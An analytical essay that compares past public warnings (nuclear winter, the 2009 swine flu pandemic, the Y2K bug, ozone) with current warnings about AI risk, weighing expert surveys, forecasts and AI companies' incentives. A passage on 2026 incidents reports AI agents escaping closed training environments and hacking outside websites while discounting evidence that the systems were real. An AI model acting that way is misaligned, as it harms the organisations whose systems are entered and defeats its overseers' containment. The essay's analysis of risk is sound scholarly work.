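Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to study a war in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs over cities. They found that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the world by more than a degree for several years. A 2019 study of a war between the United States and Russia found that summer temperatures would fall below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Schiff's *Nuclear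 Winter Update* describes it as a replay of the 1983 study with modern models. In these models, soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, so it stays up for years. Satellites recorded smoke from Canadian forest fires rising in the same way in 2017, on a much smaller scale. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review on an online forum, cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two or three years after the war.

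In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the India–Pakistan war and found instead that most of the soot would stay low and wash out, with little effect on climate. The two groups differ mainly over how much there is to burn in a modern city and how fiercely it would burn, and a climate model can't settle either question.

Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021 (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to their effects on the climate. These uncertainties multiply when the steps are combined. For example, if the amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, how much of that turns to soot and how much soot rises high enough,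 and each quantity could be half or double the best guess, the total could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best guess to sixteen times as much. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

The 1983 scientists therefore identified a danger that many specialists still take seriously, but their model was crude and they could not know how bad it would be. They acknowledged much of this in their paper, but Sagan's magazine article had far more readers and fewer caveats. The public judged them mostly by what happened in 1986 and 1991, and few people noticed that later models had partly restored the original result.

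### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new influenza virus in patients from Mexico and the United States. On 11 June, with cases confirmed in 74 countries, WHO declared a pandemic, the highest phase of its alert system. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, called the severity moderate and said most patients recovered quickly without treatment.

The announcement was literally correct, since the virus did spread around the world, but people understood "pandemic" to imply severe disease as well. Until early May, WHO's website had described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff then replaced this with a text saying that pandemics could be mild or severe, without announcing the change. WHO said that its formal definition had always depended on spread alone, but it looked to critics as if the definition had been loosened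 just in time for swine flu to qualify.

WHO's declaration of a pandemic also had financial consequences, because it activated "sleeping contracts" that several European governments had signed with vaccine makers. France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010, only 5.7 million French people had received the vaccine, and 25 million doses were due to expire by the end of the year.

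These figures come from Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members then came from 47 national parliaments. Flynn, a British member of parliament, criticised the "unjustified scares", the waste of public money and WHO's refusal to name the experts on its Emergency Committee. He suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions but did not prove it. He cited Poland, whose health minister had refused the manufacturers' terms, as an example of restraint. The assembly adopted a resolution saying that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic. The vote was 60 to one with one abstention, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010), so most of the assembly's 318 members did not take part.

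Flynn's own report exaggerates when it says that the British health department had announced that "approximately 65 000 deaths were to be expected". In July 2009 England's chief medical officer had given planners a range from 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, with the upper figure as the worst case. Flynn presented this worst case as a forecast, as American politicians had done with estimates of Soviet missiles. The officials were partly to blame, because anyone who gives the press such a range can guess that the highest number will make the headlines.

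WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review its conduct. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee. He had studied an earlier false alarm over swine flu, in 1976. Flynn welcomed the choice and quoted Fineberg's warning from 1978 that expert panels "tend toward 'group think' and over-selling". But Flynn objected that John Mackenzie, the chairman of the Emergency Committee, was also on the review. Mackenzie resigned from the review before it finished and gave evidence as a witness instead.

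Fineberg's committee answered the charge of exaggeration in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), arguing that critics should use only what people knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals in spring 2009, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died. Many were young. The committee rightly called these figures alarming, but they did not show how dangerous a typical case was. About 24 of the 899 patients died, or 2.7 per cent. If only one infected person in a hundred went to hospital, the risk of death among everyone infected would be about 0.03 per cent. Nobody knew then how many mild cases there were, and governments had to order vaccine before they could find out.

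The committee found no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO, which had delayed the declaration until spread in several regions was undeniable. But it criticized WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, having no consistent way to describe severity, stopping its regular press conferences after the declaration, and failing to admit that some criticism was fair. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged these too minor to matter but did not publish them until August 2010, when many people had already assumed the worst.

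### How many died, and what happened to trust

The 18,449 swine flu deaths that laboratories had confirmed by August 2010 were an undercount, because doctors test only a minority of the people whom influenza kills, but the low figure made the alarm look absurd. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013), a WHO-funded study, used death records from countries with about a third of the world's population and projected the results to the rest. It estimated that the pandemic caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. An ordinary influenza season kills a similar number, between 148,000 and 249,000, but the study estimated that the pandemic killed about 117,000 people under 65, roughly three times as many as a normal season.

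The toll also varied by region. In Mexico and Argentina about five people in every 100,000 died, while the average for France, Germany and Spain was 0.3. *Mortality Burden of the 2009 A/H1N1 Influenza Pandemic in France* found a death rate 2.8 times lower than in the country's ordinary influenza seasons. From what they saw around them in 2010, a European parliamentarian and a Mexican doctor could have reached opposite conclusions about whether WHO had exaggerated.

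Cooperation during the pandemic was real but slow. WHO sent drugs to 72 countries within months and eventually delivered 78 million doses of donated vaccine to 77 countries. Simonsen and colleagues say pandemic vaccine came too late to make a difference in 2009, however. In 2011 governments agreed that some manufacturers would set aside part of their production for poorer countries in the next pandemic. They did not create the emergency fund that the review had also recommended, and Fineberg complained about this in CIDRAP's *Fineberg* five years after the outbreak.

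Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of eight kinds of institution. WHO, drug companies and medical organisations lost the most, though WHO remained among the most trusted. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the swine flu pandemic.

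*Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used insurance records for about 800,000 people to track how many took the ordinary winter influenza vaccine. Before the swine flu pandemic, uptake in at-risk groups was rising each year. In the season after it, uptake fell by 12 per cent among people over 65 and by up to 25 per cent in other groups. Part of the drop was a return to normal, because uptake had risen during the pandemic, but it was still about 8 per cent below its 2008 level among the over-65s and 18 per cent below among younger people with lung disease. Among the over-65s, it kept falling until at least 2016.

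*Extension of French vaccination mandates* reports that the share of French people who disapproved of vaccination in general also rose, from under 10 per cent to almost 40 per cent in 2010, and was still almost 25 per cent in 2016. It attributes the rise mainly to the row over the 2009 campaign. Exaggeration was only one cause of that row. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* also lists the cost, secret purchasing, advisers' conflicts of interest, doubts about the vaccine's safety, and the use of special vaccination centres instead of people's own doctors. Uptake was higher in the United States, where 41 per cent of adults had taken the pandemic vaccine by the turn of the year, compared with 12 per cent in France and 11 per cent in Germany, according to *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues,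 2012). The experiments and surveys on false alarms gave mixed results, but it is hard to doubt that the episode did harm in France.

The 2009 swine flu episode may have done more harm later. France had about a billion surgical masks in stock in 2009 and 117 million at the start of 2020, when Covid-19 arrived. Budget cuts and a decision to leave some of the stockpiling to employers explain much of the decline. But after 2009, French politicians also had little to gain politically from buying supplies that might go unused.

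### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A program that subtracted 40 from 99 to find the age of someone born in 1940 would get 59 in 1999, but −40 a year later. Nobody disputed that many such programs would give wrong answers, but people disagreed about how many there were, how much depended on them and whether one failure would lead to others. In February 1999 a special committee of the US Senate called the year 2000 bug a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

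The Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion preparing for the year 2000 bug, or more than $350 per person. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives these figures but warns that nobody may ever know the true worldwide cost. Some of the money bought new systems that their owners would soon have needed anyway.

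Governments cooperated more easily on the year 2000 bug than on the other three dangers, because whoever repaired a computer got most of the benefit. The obstacle was a lack of information. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and John Koskinen, the American official in charge, thought that half of the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the next meeting, six months later, and nearly all had started serious work by then. A small centre with World Bank funding passed on what the early starters had learned.

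Even the American and Russian armed forces worked together. American officials feared that a date error might blank or garble the screens of Russia's missile-warning system, and that Russian officers might suspect an attack. Russia had broken off talks on the problem in the spring of 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but resumed them in the autumn. From late December until mid-January, about twenty Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado Springs to watch American warning data, and they had direct lines to Moscow. On 31 December American satellites detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired into Chechnya, the kind of event the officers were there to explain. The arrangement was cheap and brief, and neither side had to give up a weapon. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

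### Success or hype

The Senate committee recorded hundreds of faults in the new year, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but none that caused serious disruption. The worst known harm came to light later in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. Doctors wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a child with Down's syndrome.

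Officials said that the repairs had worked, as the preparedness paradox would suggest. Countries that had done less provided a test of this claim. In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, and feared that failures abroad would "wash up on our shores", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. No such failures reached the United States. Within days, The Economist's *Panic postponed* (2000) asked whether the United States had overspent, since other countries had spent very little and had no problems.

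The committee admitted its surprise at how few problems occurred abroad and offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries relied on computers. Late starters had done more in the last two months than anyone realised, using tools and lessons from the countries that went first, and some had simply set their computer clocks back to gain time. Multinational companies had fixed their own plants and pressed their host countries to do the same. Where repairs were late, staff stood by to run systems by hand. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* adds that poorer countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.

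These explanations are plausible, but they justify the American repairs better than they justify the warnings. If officials did not know how computerised Russian power stations were, they had no grounds for expecting widespread failures there. If Italy could do in two months what had taken America years, some of the American work could have been simpler or done later, though not all of it, because the late starters relied on tools that the early ones had paid to develop.

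Some failures abroad also went unreported. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had described some. People could keep quiet about a faulty billing system, but a national power cut would have been noticed anyway.

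Stephen Horn, who led the inquiry in the House of Representatives, also defended the federal effort. He argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that private companies had spent heavily too, and that their boards would not have allowed waste. But directors could expect lawsuits if their systems failed and only complaints if they overspent. Their spending shows that they were afraid of being caught unprepared, but not that the danger was large.

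The clearest exaggeration concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the last months of 1999 tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent. For a factory with 10,000 chips, the early estimate meant 200 to 300 failures and the later one meant probably none. The early estimate supported the most frightening stories, about planes, power grids and water supplies. By contrast, repair teams found real errors in ordinary business software and could set the clock forward to show what would have happened.

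The danger from software was therefore real, the danger from chips was much smaller than predicted, and estimates of the danger in foreign countries were largely guesswork. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was spent on each. Many people who did the repairs are still proud of them, but for much of the public "Y2K" came to mean hype. At least one prominent warner, the consultant Peter de Jager, had tried to prevent that. His 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" had done much to start the campaign. Early in 1999 he announced that the repairs were succeeding and doomsday had been avoided, but others continued to predict collapse.

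### Which warnings kept their credibility

Of the four warnings, only the one about ozone kept its credibility with both specialists and the public. It did so even though its main forecast changed by a factor of at least four in five years and the northern ozone hole NASA warned of never opened. Moderate language was not enough to protect trust in the WHO, which called the swine flu pandemic moderate from the day it declared it but still lost more trust in Switzerland than most institutions in the survey.

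Ozone scientists had an advantage because anyone with the right instrument could measure the danger, including companies that wanted them to be wrong, and the danger stayed visible after governments acted. Where year 2000 repairs succeeded, there was no failure to observe. The influenza estimates that partly vindicated WHO appeared in a medical journal four years later, long after the French had seen their unused vaccine on the news. Nuclear winter has never happened, so its credibility has depended on models and a few smoky fires.

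Openness about error also seems to matter, although the evidence is less clear. The National Academy published each new ozone figure with its reasons, and people believed the next surprising finding. WHO changed its description of a pandemic without announcing it, then denied that anything important had changed. But Thompson and Schneider corrected the nuclear winter predictions very openly, and the public took the correction as a refutation. The ozone scientists were luckier, because their last big surprise made the danger look worse.

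The remedies also differed in how much the public noticed them. Consumers hardly noticed when the gas in their refrigerators changed, so they would have had little to resent if the theory of ozone loss had been wrong. French taxpayers, however, could see that they had paid for swine flu vaccine doses that were not used.

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially when ozone did best on nearly every count. It had the best measurements, the cheapest remedy and the luckiest errors, so we cannot tell from these cases which of the three mattered most. People who issue warnings cannot control luck and have little control over the price of the remedy, but they can say at the start what measurement would show the warning to be wrong. DuPont invited the ozone scientists to do this with its promise of 1975.

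## Whether warnings about AI are inflated

Ozone scientists could measure the danger they had predicted, but nobody has proposed a measurement that would settle how dangerous AI is. The question is hard to settle partly because warnings about AI often combine three claims: that people may lose control of AI systems and even die out, that AI will help people carry out biological and cyber attacks, and that these dangers are close. Each claim rests on different evidence, and a speaker can be right about one while exaggerating another.

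### The chance of extinction

In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that the estimate covered the next ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability, so the main check on these figures is what people with less at stake believe.

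The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 of them. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A few very high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, five answers of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent also have a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

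Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. A 10 per cent estimate is therefore not inflated by Kaufmann's test, because it falls well inside the range of expert opinion. However, the survey question had no deadline, so a 10 per cent chance within ten years is a much bolder claim.

Surveys like this have weaknesses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the framing favours alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method, and four different wordings of the extinction question did produce similar answers. But people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth. The results also depend on who answers. When organisers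 of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience much the same question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. An estimate of 10 per cent is ordinary among AI researchers but about 25 times the superforecasters' figure.

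Some of the disagreement is about severity. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent, but the chance that most people would die in that time at 20 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46 per cent figure alongside other people's estimates of "doom", while noting that the word can mean extinction, disempowerment or some other catastrophe. A reader who takes that figure as the chance of mass death will more than double Christiano's actual estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano, by then at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no number in that phrase, so it is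 hard to tell whether he had become more worried about the size of the danger or mainly about its timing.

The risk estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* run from under 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. When informed people differ this much, the evidence cannot be strong enough to justify confidence in any one figure. Anyone who says flatly that superintelligence will or won't kill everyone is overstating the certainty.

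### What the incidents of 2026 add

For years, warnings that people could lose control of AI rested mostly on argument and laboratory tests. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, intruded on other organisations' computer systems. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) says the agents belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) says that some agents hacked into outside websites after companies had let them get out of closed training environments. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

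These incidents count against a common reassurance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) described AI models as tools that do nothing "unless they are told to by humans". The agents were doing what people had told them to do, but in places where nobody wanted them to do it. The paper did expect this kind of problem, in which systems follow badly specified instructions too literally, and said researchers had plenty of time to fix it.

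The incidents do not show a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. They are better evidence that companies can fail to contain an agent than that nobody could contain it. How much they should raise a listener's estimate of the risk depends on how likely such incidents would be in a safe world, meaning one not heading for catastrophe. If a listener put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10 per cent, and was sure that a world heading for one would have incidents like these, the estimate should rise to 14 per cent if a safe world would have them two times in three, and to 25 per cent if it would have them one time in three. Careless testing can cause intrusions in either world, which favours the smaller increase.

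Still, outsiders could check these incidents, unlike almost all other evidence about losing control of AI. The organisations whose systems the agents entered could look for traces of the intrusion, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the AI companies' word.

### Help with biological and cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are the best-supported of the three dangers. The incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems, and attackers have deliberately used the same abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Warnings that AI will help hackers therefore describe something that already happens. Warnings that it will bring down a country's power supply or banks are still forecasts, because breaking into a system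 is only one step towards lasting damage, and defenders can use AI too.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In early 2024 the research institute RAND published an experiment in which small teams planned a biological attack. Teams with access to a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. A year later researchers tested models on practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. The best model got about 44 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own fields. Models had improved greatly, but someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice.

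In a study of 272 specialists that MIT Sloan describes, the experts' estimates of catastrophic risks were far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. The study's examples of catastrophic misuse included hacking and the design of bioweapons. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, it said only that it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic training to make bioweapons. That was an honest way to describe weak evidence. But, like the line about the smoking gun and the mushroom cloud, it leaves sceptics to prove a negative. If no attack comes, the preparedness paradox will apply, and it will be hard to tell whether the warning was inflated or the safeguards worked.

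### How soon

Claims that powerful AI is near are the easiest to check, and in recent years their doubters have made the larger errors. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same month, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

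The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested at coding and optimisation. Coding and optimisation are only parts of AI research, and they have clear answers, but Brookings' comparison with a technician looked outdated within 16 months.

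Forecasters have since changed their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from the spring of 2026 that asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of between three and four hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. In METR's earlier work, the task length at 80 per cent success was about a fifth of the length at 50 per cent. If that ratio still holds on the new tasks, 27 hours at 50 per cent corresponds to more than five at 80 per cent, so even the updated forecasts for the end of 2026 were probably too low.

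Some predictions about AI have been too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but it was not doing so across the software industry that autumn. Forecasts about general intelligence are the vaguest. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two descriptions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly shows how much the answers depend on wording.

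Much of the fear of a very near catastrophe depends on the further claim that AI will automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about this idea in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the danger of extinction seriously, but cautions that AI's help with research does not yet prove that a sustained, largely autonomous process of this kind exists. METR's results are good evidence that AI is improving fast, but they do not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun.

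### GPT-2 and the open letters of 2023

Critics often say that people in AI have raised false alarms before, usually citing OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment. Other researchers soon built similar models. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

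OpenAI's own warning about GPT-2 was modest. It concerned deception and nuisance rather than disaster, and OpenAI said it was unsure. Headlines that called the model too dangerous to release made the warning sound far worse. OpenAI did expect the harm too soon. GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to fraudsters, but within a few years better models made cheap machine-written spam and fake reviews common. OpenAI still lost some credibility over the episode, and people bring it up whenever a company holds back a model.

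In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, but two months later they signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

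Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed. The absence of a catastrophe does not refute either text, because neither gave a date or a probability for one. The ozone forecasts were better in this respect, since a warning without a number or a date can neither clearly fail nor earn trust by succeeding. The letter did suggest urgency, though, and a reader in 2023 could fairly have taken it to mean that the next generation of models might be dangerous. Those models have since been released without causing a catastrophe.

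Some proposals of the time show clearer inflation. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy institute, recommended that models trained with as few as 10²³ operations face outside audits and strict security, and be withdrawn if their developers could not prove them trustworthy. Meta had already published Llama 2, which exceeded that threshold and did no great harm. Rules this strict make sense only if models of that size might be very dangerous, though proposing them is not the same as predicting harm.

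### What the companies stand to gain

The most popular argument that AI warnings are inflated is that the companies giving them stand to gain. The Associated Press wrote in September 2026 that AI companies could gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from their planned stock market listings by saying that their own products endangered humanity, since such warnings let a company present itself as both powerful and careful. The companies might also help to write rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

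*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives avoid it by directing attention to harms that have not happened. He points out that European officials were discussing discrimination and deepfakes until 2023, when the president of the European Commission repeated the words of the one-sentence statement and praised voluntary rules. He also says none of the executives who signed the March letter kept to the pause.

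That accusation applies mainly to Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, who had already registered a new AI company, xAI. Its first model came out after the six months had ended and was weaker than GPT-4, so he may not have broken the letter's terms. But someone who founds a competitor while asking others to stop has made no sacrifice that would show the concern is sincere. The argument about European law is weaker. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the version the European Union adopted in 2024 did. If executives hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it partly had the opposite effect.

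Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster, whereas AI companies warn of it. He takes this difference as a sign of the AI companies' cunning, but it could equally be a sign that they believe what they say, since warning that a product might cause human extinction is not a proven way to sell it.

Even if the critics are right and the companies' warnings are uninformative, listeners should judge the danger by the other evidence, not conclude that it is small. The campaign group Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) comes close to this position. The group's director, Evan Greer, said nobody could really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that the technology was dangerous and Congress should listen to independent experts instead.

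### Distraction, confusion and fear

Other critics focus less on the motive for the warnings than on their effect on public debate. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, and that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that when the debate is framed as apocalypse or redemption, people are expected to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

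This objection could be right even if every warning were accurate, because it is about priorities. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in 2025. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments could not show whether the same is true of legislators, who have limited time, or newspapers, which have limited space.

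Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is confused. He argues that nobody has defined it coherently, and that people wrongly imagine a machine that acquires its own goals and the physical power to pursue them. The survey answers of 2047 and 2116 support his point about the definition. His criticism weakens predictions of when AGI will arrive more than it weakens warnings about particular abilities, because an agent can break into the wrong computer whether or not it counts as AGI.

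Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, borrowed the term "threat inflation" from political science in a 2013 article on what he called technopanics. He argued that appeals to fear about new technologies lead governments to restrict them before anyone has shown harm, which prevents inventions that would have done good. The French vaccine orders of 2009 illustrate the kind of waste he has in mind. But he explains why inflated warnings do harm, not how to identify them. Much of his article also concerns online privacy and children's safety, and few leading specialists in those fields, unlike in AI, thought the dangers could include human extinction.

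### The case that the warners mean it

Scott Alexander, a writer who has long been worried about AI, calls stories that attribute warnings about AI to corporate self-interest "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He first points to concern outside the companies. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November, Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable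 general systems.

The estimates that *The AI Risk Spectrum* collected from well-known people do not follow their financial interests either.

| Person | Position | Estimated chance of "doom" |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Academic computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of a non-profit institute | Over 95% |
| Elon Musk | Head of an AI company | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
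| Yoshua Bengio | Academic computer scientist | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Then at Meta, now head of his own AI company | Under 0.01% |

The company heads are about as worried as Bengio and Hinton, and the least worried person also has a company. But seven famous people are not a fair sample. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey, and the researchers who ran it complained that the variety of views in their field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

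Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. This is good evidence that he is sincere but weaker evidence that he is right, since he formed the belief years before the systems that now serve as evidence for it existed. People who expected AI to become very powerful were also more likely to found AI companies, so it isn't surprising that many founders are afraid of it.

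Some people have given up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the threat, but he could not have known it would. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". These costly signals are stronger evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech before a stock market listing.

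Alexander has therefore answered the claim that companies invented the danger, but not every claim about their interests. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his company, or time his warnings for the most profit. The Associated Press reported that the companies treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to advertise their own caution, though he had called for a pause. Listeners have more reason to suspect the rules a company proposes than its account of the danger, because many more outsiders share its worries than its views on regulation.

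### Fear as a way to get cooperation

Harold Urey began his 1946 article by saying that he wrote to frighten people. No prominent AI researcher seems to have been so blunt, but several have openly hoped that a shared worry would bring rivals together. In a 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then at OpenAI, feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He said that he and his colleagues agreed that safety was important, and asked about those who would join the race later: "Can we make them cooperate as well? My hope is that we can."

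The organisers of the one-sentence statement were just as open, writing in their introduction that it was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge of this kind helps people coordinate, because someone who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, told *The New York Times* that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Keeping it to one sentence also meant that people could sign it even if they disagreed about the odds, the timing and the solution. Hinton has argued to governments that they will cooperate to stop AI from taking over because none of them wants it to, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war.

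This is evidence of an intention to use concern about AI, but not of an intention to exaggerate. Campaigners have disagreed about when one becomes the other. Some think politicians will never act urgently on a message full of qualifications. Others have warned since 2023 that if people hear mainly about extinction and several uneventful years follow, the public will stop listening just as the danger becomes serious. The first group faces the temptation that Schneider described, while the second has in effect recognised for itself that campaigners can lose credibility this way.

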